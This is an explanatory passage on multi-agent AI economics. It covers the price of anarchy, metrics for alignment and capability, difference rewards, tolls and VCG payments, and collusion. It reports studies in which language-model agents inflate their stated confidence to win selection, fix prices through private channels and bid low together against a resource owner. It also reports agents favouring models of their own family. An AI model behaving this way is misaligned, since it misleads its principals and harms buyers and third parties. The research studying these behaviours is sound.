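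The definition compares the equilibrium with the best fixed set of choices. If the cars could also toss a coin to decide which one takes route A, each would have an expected utility of 4, and the ratio would rise from 1.15 to 4/3. The ratio also depends on the zero point used to measure utility. With a zero point of 1.6, sharing A is the best outcome and the ratio is 1.

To bound the price of anarchy for whole classes of games, the paper replaces the sums in the smoothness argument with products. The new argument compares any two sets of choices, s and t. It takes what each agent would get if it alone switched from s to its part of t, and assumes that the Nash welfare of these amounts is at least 1/Λ times the Nash welfare of t. At an equilibrium, every agent already gets at least what it would get by switching, so the equilibrium's Nash welfare is at least 1/Λ times the best possible, and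 the price of anarchy is at most Λ. The same bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria if Nash welfare is applied to the agents' expected gains.

One application is to agents that each choose a single resource whose value falls as more agents use it. If the value never falls faster than 1/xᵖ as the number of users x grows, the price of anarchy is at most 2ᵖ, because agents who switch to their places in the best plan find, on average, at most twice as many users there as the plan would assign. Route A meets this condition with p = 1, since it is worth 6 to a car alone and 3 to each car when two use it. Route B doesn't, because its value drops to 0 when both cars use it.

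### Measuring the loss to principals

The cars' utilities may also be the wrong ones to count. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, the passengers have different payoffs from their cars:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Both passengers do best when passenger 1 is on the beachfront and car 2 is on the autobahn, which gives the passengers an average of 5. But the cars' equilibrium is still for both to take A, which gives the passengers an average of 2.5. The passengers therefore lose half of their best average, compared with a quarter for the cars.

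Sourbut and colleagues trace such losses to four properties. Two concern alignment, which depends on what the agents want, and two concern capability, which depends on how well they play. To compare preferences, the researchers first rescale each utility function by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of its size.

- **Individual alignment (IA)** measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It equals 1 minus half the distance between their rescaled utility functions. It is 1 if their preferences are the same and 0 if they are opposite. In the example, it is 1/3 for car 1 and 5/6 for car 2.
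- **Individual capability (IC)** measures how well an agent responds to the others. It is the share of the difference between its worst and best available responses that it manages to secure. If car 2 is on A, car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If it takes A only 90% of the time, it expects 2.9 and has a capability of 0.9.
- **Collective alignment (CA)** measures how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about their total. It equals 1 minus the average distance, giving more weight to agents with larger utilities. For the two cars, it is 1/3.
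- **Collective capability (CC)** measures how much of the loss the agents avoid by working together. It is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that they are sure to close, if each is individually capable.

The cars' average is 3 at equilibrium and 4 at best, so cars that reach 3.5 have a collective capability of 0.5. Even a perfect score would leave them short of the unattainable ideal of 6. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the ideal and the best achievable average is at most

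K × (average size of the agents' utility functions) × (1 − CA),

where K depends on how one measures distance. In this example K is 1 and the average size is 3, so the limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, exactly the gap between 6 and 4.

Collective capability complements the price of anarchy by showing how much the agents do lose, rather than how much they could. It also avoids one problem with units, because adding a constant to car 2's payoffs shifts all three averages equally and leaves the score at 0.5. Multiplying car 2's payoffs by 10 still distorts the score, because a split with car 1 on A then has a lower average than the equilibrium.

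The main theorem uses these measures to limit L, the gap between the principals' best average utility and the average they actually get:

L ≤ (4K/n)[m₁(1 − IA₁) + … + mₙ(1 − IAₙ)] + r[(E − F) + (1 − CC)(M − E)] + R.

The first term is the loss from agents wanting something different from their principals, and mᵢ is the size of principal i's utility function. The second term covers the agents' own failures. M is their best average utility, E is their average at the worst equilibrium, and F is the lowest average they could get when each makes mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. E − F is the loss from individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(M − E) is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder R covers differences in how the agents and principals weight the parties.

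For the cars at equilibrium, the first term is 2.33 and the rest adds 1.33, so the passengers lose at most 3.67. Their actual loss is 2.5. The bound rules out nothing in this case because it is higher than 3.5, the passengers' loss in the worst case, when both cars take B. The theorem is more useful for explaining where losses come from than for predicting them when agents are poorly aligned.

The effects of individual mistakes can also vary widely. If one car takes B by mistake a tenth of the time, the cars' total rises from 6 to 6.2. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with an ideal equilibrium, tiny errors can leave the agents with close to the worst possible result.

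### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average utility rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment limited what the principals could get even when everything else was favourable.

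Further runs used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The same pattern appeared, but the theorem's limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The experiments are better evidence for the general relationship than for how much each measure matters in practice. The games had random payoffs and no structure such as roads or markets, and the agents could not randomise their choices.

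A second experiment estimated the measures from limited observations, using 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which an observer may never see. Observing agents only when they act together also doesn't show how well each would do alone.

The paper estimates collective capability by dividing the lowest average utility observed when the agents work together by the highest. This gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that utilities are never negative. If the two cars' observed averages range from 3.5 to 4, the estimate is 3.5/4, or 0.875, although their actual collective capability is 0.5.

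### Why good scores can still lead to bad outcomes

Agents that want almost the same thing can still lose nearly all the utility available to them. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In one version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value between 2 and 100. If the claims match, the airline pays each owner that amount. If they differ, it pays both owners the lower claim, but adds 2 for the owner who claimed less and subtracts 2 for the owner who claimed more.

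Both travellers would be happy with 100 each, and their payments never differ by more than 4. But if one claims 100, the other can get 101 by claiming 99. The first then does better by claiming 98, and so on down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, so the price of anarchy is 50. As the highest permitted claim increases, the travellers' preferences become more similar and collective alignment approaches 1, but so does the share of the possible gain that they lose. This happens because collective alignment compares preferences across all outcomes, while the equilibrium depends on small differences between neighbouring ones.

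High collective capability would solve this problem, for example by letting the travellers make a binding agreement to claim 100. But even perfect collective capability and perfect individual alignment guarantee the principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, as mentioned in the first section, and its average utility can be far below the highest possible.

Suppose each car now has exactly its passenger's preferences, but passenger 2 is on the way to hospital and has three times as much at stake. Passenger 1's payoffs are the same as car 1's original ones, and passenger 2's are three times car 2's. The cars' own utilities add up to the same total with either split, so they might send car 1 to A and car 2 to B. Both splits are Pareto-optimal, but this one gives the passengers 6 and 6, a total of 12, while the other would give them 2 and 18, a total of 20.

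The higher total is guaranteed only if the cars' utilities are in the same proportion as their passengers' utilities. Car 2's utilities would have to be three times as large as car 1's, and the cars would then prefer the second split by 20 to 12. Choosing that factor of 3 requires comparing utilities between the passengers.

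## When can self-interested agents reach the best total?

The two cars lose 2 of a possible 8 because each ignores the delay it causes the other. If each car's utility depended only on its own route, both could take their favourite and the total would be as high as possible. When agents affect one another, selfish choices can still lead to a good total if something such as a price or a well-designed reward makes each agent take those effects into account.

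### Markets and aligned games

A price makes a buyer take account of what other people would pay for the same thing. Economists formalize this idea in the first welfare theorem, which assumes that traders take prices as given and always want more of something, and that everything they care about has a price. Under these assumptions, the outcome is Pareto-optimal if supply equals demand for every good.

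To prove this, suppose another division of the goods made one trader better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, that trader's new goods must cost more than its income, or it would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least their income, since anyone who could be as well off for less money would have spent the difference on more goods. The new division therefore costs more than all incomes together. But total income equals the value of all the available goods, so there aren't enough goods for the new division.

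The theorem does not guarantee the largest total utility. Suppose one trader owns 100 loaves, another owns nothing, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of loaves it eats. The second trader has nothing to offer, so they don't trade. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, with a total utility of 10, but an even split would give about 14.1. The theorem does not apply when traders can influence prices, for example by fixing them together, or when side effects have no price, like the delay on route A.

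Agents can also reach a good total without a market if what benefits each agent also benefits the system. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if any change made by one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the world utility. A weaker condition, that any change benefiting every agent raises the world utility, does not guarantee a good total. Rush-hour traffic meets this condition but still jams, because no driver alone can make the changes that would benefit everyone.

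Self-interested agents can miss the best total even when their gains track a common number. For the two cars, that number is 7 when they share A, 6 when they split up and 0 when they share B. Whenever one car switches, its utility changes by exactly as much as this number. But the number is highest when they share A, while the total is highest when they split up.

Even in a factored system, selfish agents can settle on a total below the best. Suppose two drivers each receive 10 if both keep right, 8 if both keep left, and 0 if they choose different sides. Once both keep left, neither gains by switching alone. Wolpert and Tumer therefore promise only a local maximum, which no single agent can improve on.

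### Difference rewards

A designer who builds the agents can choose their rewards. Wolpert and Tumer require that the rewards make the system factored and that each agent can detect its own effect on its reward, which they call learnability. These requirements can conflict. Suppose two agents each choose a number, positive or negative, and the world utility is the product of the two. A reward that depends only on an agent's own number is easy to learn from, but whether raising that number increases the world utility depends on the sign of the other agent's number, so such a reward cannot make the system factored.

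Rewarding every agent with the world utility makes the system factored automatically, and it works for the two cars. In a large system, though, the other agents' actions make it hard for each agent to detect its own effect. Suppose each agent adds either 1 or −1 to the world utility, and the others choose at random. With 100 others, their combined contribution typically varies by about 10 either way, while the agent's own choice makes a difference of 2. The agent would need to try each action about 200 times for that difference to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. With 10,000 others, it would need about 20,000 tries of each action.

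Tumer and Wolpert conclude in *A Survey of Collectives* that shared rewards work for small groups but not for hundreds or thousands of agents. In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) compare shared rewards to stock options, which usually motivate people better in a small company, where employees can see how their work affects the share price.

The remedy is to subtract what the agent can't influence. Subtracting the same amount from the reward for each of an agent's options doesn't change which option is best, so the system stays factored. To make the reward easier to learn from, the amount should include as much as possible of what the other agents contribute. The usual choice is the world utility with the agent's action replaced by a fixed baseline, such as being absent:

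Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here G is the world utility, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is what the others do and bᵢ is the baseline. The expression is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer named the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the example with 100 others, an absent agent contributes 0, so the difference reward is 1 or −1, and the agent only has to try each action once to learn which is better.

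For the two cars, let the world utility be the sum of their utilities and the baseline an absent car. Car 2 alone gets 6 on A or 2 on B, so car 1's difference rewards are:

| | Car 2 on A | Car 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 6 − 6 = 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Each car now does best on whichever route the other isn't using, so both ways of splitting up are equilibria and sharing A no longer is. The cars still have to settle which of them takes B. If they can't, they may end up in a third equilibrium, where each takes A with probability 0.8 and the expected total is only 6.4. The rewards also leave the split as unequal as before.

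### Tolls

A designer usually can't change what passengers want, but a road authority can charge them. Suppose each car that shares A pays a toll worth 3 units of utility. Sharing A is then worth 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than the 2 from taking B. Having A alone is still worth 6. One car therefore takes A and the other takes B, so neither pays the toll.

Any toll above 1 would have separated these two cars. The reason to charge 3 is that a car joining the other on A lowers the other's utility by that amount, from 6 to 3. A toll equal to this harm leads to the right choice even if the authority doesn't know what the trip is worth to the car paying it. Suppose sharing A were worth 4.5 to car 1 instead of 3. The total would be 7.5 if both cars took A and 8 if car 1 moved to B. A toll of 1.5 would leave car 1 on A, because 4.5 − 1.5 is more than the 2 it would get on B, but a toll of 3 would move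 it to B. On Pigou's two roads, the toll on the narrow road would be worth half an hour of a driver's time by the same principle, and it would send half the drivers to the wide one.

The difference reward and the toll are closely related. When the baseline is the system without the car, a car's difference reward is its own utility minus the harm it does to the others. Tumer and Agogino point out the similarity to Vickrey's tolls, but difference rewards can also use other baselines, which sometimes make learning easier.

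### The bar problem

Early tests of difference rewards used a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) used a version in which 168 simple learning agents each chose one of seven nights every week. A night with y people was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the system, which is highest when six people come.

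The agents far outnumbered the good places. Spreading them evenly would put 24 agents in the bar each night, for a weekly total of about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

The experiment compared three rewards over 50 runs. The first divided each night's value equally among the agents who came, and the second gave every agent the total for the week. The third, the difference reward, gave each agent the week's total minus what it would have been if that agent had stayed at home. Suppose a seventh agent joins a night with six. The night's value falls slightly, from 2.21 to 2.18. The new agent's equal share is still 0.31, which makes the night look attractive, but its difference reward is −0.03.

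Agents with the difference reward reached the best total. Agents rewarded with the weekly total also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those with the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long. Agents given equal shares performed poorly and got worse as they learned, because they crowded into the nights that looked best.

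The total also depends on the baseline each agent is compared with. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, ran a 60-agent version 100 times, for 500 weeks each time. Comparing each agent with an average agent, whose attendance was spread evenly over the week, quickly gave the best total. Comparing it with an absent agent did nearly as well. Comparing it with an agent who came every night did badly because the reward then depended on attendance on all the other nights, even though the system was still factored.

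Rewarding agents only for their own results can be worse than not training them at all. Tumer and Agogino simulated 40 vehicles collecting tokens on a grid. When each vehicle's reward was the value of the tokens it picked up, they all headed for the same valuable corner and collected less than vehicles moving at random. Vehicles with difference rewards collected far more.

Difference rewards can also mislead agents that influence one another's later choices. Wolpert and colleagues tested this by making two followers copy each leader's choice of night. The reward calculation removed the leader but kept the followers, who had chosen that night only because the leader did. With payoffs designed to exploit this error, performance fell over time. It recovered when the program grouped agents whose choices moved together and gave each group a shared reward, calculated by removing the whole group.

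### Credit in teams of AI agents

Teams of language models face the same problem when they receive one reward for a finished task. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that shared rewards can encourage free-riding. It proposes crediting each agent by comparing the team's result with what the team would have achieved without that agent.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single message rather than a whole agent. If a team communicates only through recorded text, a program can return to any point in the record, substitute another message and let the rest of the team finish the task. Unlike the calculation in the leader–follower test, this lets the other agents respond to the change. In a two-agent team, rankings of the alternatives based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference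 based on 16 reruns. A model trained to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. The method works only if the record contains everything that affects the later agents, which may not be the case if they act on the outside world.

Chen and colleagues also explain that removing an agent compares its message with silence. This shifts the credit for all the agent's possible messages at that point by the same amount. The messages keep the same order when ranked by credit, as the theory of difference rewards predicts, but credit becomes hard to compare between agents.

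### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

Another approach is to give agents a concern for one another, such as a dislike of being far ahead or behind. Earlier methods required each agent to see the others' rewards, but rival carmakers, for instance, would have no reason to disclose their cars' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies that model to what another agent observes and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

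In the game Clean Up, five agents earn 1 for every apple they eat. Apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns nothing, and agents that cared only about themselves rarely did it. Agents that saw one another's true rewards and wanted the others to do well collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. But the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that estimated one another's rewards, disliked inequality and took account of future rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Their Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70 for the most productive group.

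Those two groups differed in both their preferences and what they could see. When both kinds of agent disliked inequality, the ones using estimates still collected more than those using true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards can mislead, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too.

The method still requires agents to have one another's observations and actions during training, and its estimates match the true rewards only if all agents value the same things. In a game where agents must leave enough apples to regrow, those with true rewards collected more than those with estimates. The version that had shared the work evenly stopped cooperating when agents could see only part of the map. Unlike a difference reward, a social preference doesn't guarantee that raising an agent's reward also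 raises the total.

### Why agents exaggerate

A designer who can't set the agents' goals may have to ask what they want. Suppose having A alone is worth 7 to car 2 instead of 6, with everything else unchanged. The highest total is now 9, with car 2 on A and car 1 on B. If a planner gives A to whichever car reports the higher value, car 1 can report 8 and get 6 instead of 2. Car 2 then has reason to report 9, and soon the reports contain no useful information.

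AI agents also exaggerate. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents competed to have their web-search results selected, with two places available for each query. When selection depended on stated confidence, the agents raised theirs by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Rewarding accuracy as well reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. Near the cutoff, a slight exaggeration barely reduces accuracy and can win a place.

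Better voting rules can't, in general, remove the incentive to lie. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is related to Arrow's theorem. If agents may rank three or more options in any order and any option can win, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by lying is a dictatorship. Payments can avoid this limit because they add something that all the agents value.

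### Payments that make honesty pay

The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets it out in three steps. Each agent reports its utility for every option, the mechanism chooses the option with the highest reported total, and each agent pays for the loss it causes the others:

tᵢ = (the most the others could have got without agent i) − (what the others get now).

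Car 2 gets route A, so car 1 gets 2 on B instead of the 6 it would have got on A. Car 2 pays the difference of 4 and keeps 7 − 4 = 3. Car 1 pays nothing, because car 2 would have got 7 with or without it.

Now suppose car 1 claims that A is worth 8. The reported total is 10 with car 1 on A and 9 with car 2 there, so car 1 gets A. It pays 5, because car 2's utility falls from 7 to 2. Car 1's true utility on A is only 6, so it ends up with 1, when it would have had 2 by telling the truth.

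Truthful reporting is an agent's best strategy, whatever the other agents report. After paying, an agent is left with its own true utility plus the others' reported utilities from the chosen option, minus an amount its report cannot affect. It therefore does best when the mechanism chooses the option that maximizes the sum of those utilities, which the mechanism does if the agent reports truthfully.

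The amount car 2 keeps under VCG resembles a difference reward, except that VCG lets the other agents change their choices after one is removed. A difference reward would leave car 1 on B, where it gets 2, and credit car 2 with 9 − 2 = 7. VCG lets car 1 move to A, where it gets 6, and credits car 2 with 9 − 6 = 3.

### What the payments can't do

Car 2 pays 4 and car 1 receives nothing, so the payments don't balance and someone else has to take the money. If that money is wasted, the cars are left with 9 − 4 = 5 between them, less than the 6 they would get by sharing A without a mechanism. Returning the money to the cars can restore the motive to lie. If each car received half of the payment, car 1 could gain by reporting 6.9 instead of 6. It still wouldn't get A, but car 2 would pay 4.9, so car 1's share would rise from 2 to 2.45.

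*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a method that balances the budget by basing payments on the expected effect of each report, given known probabilities for the agents' preferences. But this generally conflicts with voluntary participation, since some agents would do better to stay out. In cases like this one, VCG guarantees only that an agent ends up with at least zero. Car 1 may still refuse to take part, because it gets 2 with the mechanism and would get 3 from sharing A without it.

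As with road pricing, the payments are sure to produce the highest total welfare only if money matters equally to everyone.

Groups can manipulate the mechanism even when no agent can do so alone. Suppose car 1 agrees to report that A is worth only 2 to it. Car 2 then gets A for nothing, saves 4 and can pass half of that to car 1. Both cars gain at the expense of whoever collects the payments.

One agent can achieve something similar by pretending to be several. Suppose a fast lane has two places available. A convoy needs both and values them at 10, while a rival company values the pair at 8. If both are honest, the convoy wins and pays 8. But the rival could register as two separate companies, each claiming that a single place is worth 10. Giving them one place each then produces a reported total of 20. If either false company were removed, the best total for the remaining bidders would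 be 10, which they already get, so neither false company pays anything. The rival gets both places, and the true total falls from 10 to 8.

AI agents may not respond to incentives as the theory predicts. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two language models, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close enough to its true value that the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Such small errors could change the winner if two bidders had nearly the same value.

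Zhou and colleagues tested payments on their overconfident agents, which had a tool to calculate the payoff for each report. With a reward for accuracy alone, 75.3% still crossed the cutoff. When the payments also cancelled the benefit of being selected, this fell to 2.1%. Adding a VCG-style charge lowered it to 0.8%, but the selection then matched the one based on the agents' original beliefs less often, down from 92.5% of cases to 85.5%. Most of the improvement came from cancelling that benefit. The charge was more useful in simulations where agents slightly misjudged their payoffs. There, it reduced the share of errors that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

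Even an agent with no motive to lie can be misled about what it wants. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for AI agents, cites experiments in which the wording of product listings changed what agents chose to buy. An agent influenced this way could report its preferences honestly and still pay for something its principal doesn't want.

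## When does cooperation among agents harm others?

If one car under-reports the value of the fast road so that the other can use it for free, the two cars cooperate successfully at the expense of whoever collects the payments. This can raise or lower system-level utility, depending on whether the collector belongs to the system.

### A cartel and its customers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Buyers gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and what they pay for it, which adds up to Q²/2.

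If each seller maximises its own profit, each sells 4 units. This is the Nash equilibrium, because a seller whose rival sells 4 earns q(8 − q) by selling q units, which is highest at q = 4. If the sellers form a cartel, they sell only 3 units each to raise the price.

| | Quantity | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Competition | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
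| Highest total | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The cartel requires cooperation because either seller could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by selling 4.5 units while the other kept to 3. Compared with competition, the cartel raises the sellers' total from 32 to 36, so an observer who counts only the sellers prefers it. But it costs the buyers 14, which lowers the total for everyone from 64 to 54. An observer who counts both groups would prefer the cartel only if they valued money more than 3.5 times as highly for the sellers as for the buyers.

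The price of anarchy happens to be 1.125 for both groups (36/32 for the sellers and 72/64 for everyone). But the sellers would recover their loss by selling less, whereas they would have to sell more to maximize the total for everyone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, according to what the agents want and whether cooperation between them is desirable:

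- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, like the two driving models that pulled over to opposite sides of the road.
- **Conflict:** agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. This includes overfishing as well as war. It also includes the two cars sharing route A if they could have tossed a coin for it, because both would have preferred the toss.
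- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they should be competing, as when firms fix prices.

How an observer classifies a behaviour can depend on whose interests the observer counts. If only two competing sellers count, their competition is a conflict, because both would earn more in a cartel. Forming the cartel resolves that conflict, but it is collusion once the observer also counts the buyers.

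Collusion between people is usually secret and usually breaks a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI collusion may differ, because a simple pricing algorithm may have no intention to collude and existing law may not cover what it does. Agents that aren't rivals can also collude if they share a goal that their overseers don't.

The three types need different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes miscoordination as a "proper failure" that common standards and better error handling can reduce, whereas conflict and collusion follow from agents pursuing their own utility. Greater capability may therefore reduce miscoordination but worsen conflict and collusion, as Hammond and colleagues also warn.

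### Price-fixing by AI agents

Pricing software may already have raised prices outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that margins rose where both stations had adopted the software but not where only one had.

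Language models can collude more openly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), groups of three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

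When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react if one of them undercut the others. In the market with two sellers, a seller that undercuts the cartel price gains 2.25 in the first round. If the other seller responds by competing from then on, the first seller loses 2 in every later round. This threat deters any seller that values profit in the next round at more than about 53% of the same profit now. Without such a threat, high prices might persist only because no seller has tried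 a lower price.

Larger cartels are harder to sustain. With five sellers in the same market, a seller who cheats gains 5.76 in the first round and then loses 3.2 in each later round, so the threat deters only sellers with a discount factor above about 0.64. The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) broadly fit this pattern. Patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic's results suggest that a private channel may offset the difficulty of colluding in larger groups.

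Mixing different kinds of agents can also prevent collusion. In the same experiments, prices stayed near the competitive level when language models faced Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and did not respond to the models' attempts to coordinate. Mixing language models from different companies has less predictable effects. Lee had four small models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set prices for four firms over 200 rounds. The prompt asked each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination, and the agents could not communicate. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times and reported the sellers' profits and the buyers' gains separately. Adding them gives the total for everyone:

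| Sellers | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0.326 | 1.020 | 1.346 |
| Cartel benchmark | 0.804 | 0.360 | 1.164 |
| Four Claude | 0.706 | 0.499 | 1.205 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.764 | 0.353 | 1.117 |
| One of each model | 0.335 | 0.978 | 1.313 |
| Four GPT | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.545 |

Of the 11 markets, the one with two Gemini and two Claude agents made the most profit for sellers, but its buyers did about as badly as they would under a cartel. The market with one agent from each model was close to competitive. Across all combinations, though, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets.

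Low profits can look like a sign of fierce competition, but they did not always mean that buyers were doing well. The four GPT sellers earned less than competing firms would because their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the cartel price of 2.05, and many customers stopped buying. Both buyers and sellers did worse than under a cartel.

The seller that pushed prices up was often not the one that profited. Gemini had the highest average opening price of any model, and prices settled higher in markets where it took part. But when two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and charging six cents less was enough to earn each DeepSeek firm clearly more profit. A regulator looking for the firm that raised prices could miss the firm that gained most from them.

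### When bidders all bid low

Buyers can collude too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, with each agent receiving a share proportional to its bid. In the two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and receives half the resource, which is worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they receive the same shares but each gains 0.9.

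The agents moved towards low bids over repeated games. In one round, an agent bid 0.1 and its opponent bid 0.2. The agent then calculated that it had earned 0.566, more than at the start, and that both would earn 0.90 if the opponent matched its bid. The prompt had helped the agents find this strategy by explaining that lower bids would benefit both of them and suggesting that they punish an opponent who took advantage. Agents told to maximise only their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium.

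Yao and colleagues define the "social optimal solution" as the outcome with the highest total for the agents. That total leaves out the owner of the resource, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2. The two bidders gain the 0.8 that the owner loses, so if the owner is counted too, the total is 2 either way.

Low bids do reduce the total when supply depends on what the bidders pay. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) studies a network link whose manager supplies more capacity when users pay more. The total is the users' utility minus the cost of supply, so payments cancel out. Suppose two users value each unit of capacity at 2, supplying f units costs f²/2, and the manager charges f per unit, the cost of the last unit. Bidding separately, the users pay 2.25 for 1.5 units. Together they gain 0.75 and the manager gains 1.125 after costs, for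 a total of 1.875. If the users collude, they can pay 1 for one unit and raise their combined gain to 1, but the manager's gain falls to 0.5 and the total falls to 1.5.

Yao and colleagues' second game had a similar problem. Two agents each chose a quantity and earned that quantity times (15 minus their combined quantity). Both started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 and had cut back to 3.75 by the fifth round, which raised their joint payoff from 50 to 56.25. They also defended this arrangement: when the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first had cut back to 2.5.

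In this game the agents are buyers, and the price equals the combined quantity they buy. If the price also equals the seller's cost for the last unit, the seller's profit falls from 50 to 28.1 when the agents cooperate by buying less. The total for everyone, including the seller, falls from 100 to 84.4, out of a possible 112.5. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) proves that selfish choices lose at most a third of the best total in games like this. Yao and colleagues cite a loss of that size to show why agents need to cooperate. But that limit applies to the total including the seller, which reaches 89% of its maximum when the agents choose separately and only 75% when they cooperate.

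Yao and colleagues explain the agents' behaviour with a formula in which each agent adds θ times the others' estimated payoffs to its own and includes a penalty for acting differently from them. If we drop the penalty and apply the formula to the market with two sellers, each seller offers 12/(3 + θ) units. Selfish sellers (θ = 0) offer 4 units each, while sellers that care about each other's profit as much as their own (θ = 1) offer 3 each, as a cartel would. If they also cared equally about the buyers, they would offer 12 units in total, and the combined gain would reach its maximum of 72.

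### When agents care about one another

AI agents may already have some concern for the welfare of others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define "welfare regard" as a tendency to consider the possible welfare of others for its own sake, whether or not those others are useful. They looked for signs of it in five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) across seven settings. In three of these, the model shared scarce resources with a coworker. In the other four, it managed an agent that was receiving hostile comments on its code, met a fellow agent struggling with a proof, monitored a hostile conversation, or designed experiments that might harm another model.

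Across the settings, Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard an average of 38% of the time, and the other models 27% to 32%. The models differed greatly in the kind of help they gave. Grok was the most willing to give up its place in a computing queue but almost never comforted another agent. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, and GPT did the reverse.

Claude and Gemini also showed more regard for models of their own family. Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for the rest 36% of the time. In one of the resource-sharing settings, the other model's label affected Claude's choices more than its behaviour did. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of trials when GPT-5.5 was labelled as Opus 4.8, but with the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when that was labelled as GPT-5.5. Such favouritism could also harm people. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose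 agent gives better terms to customers represented by Claude than to those represented by GPT.

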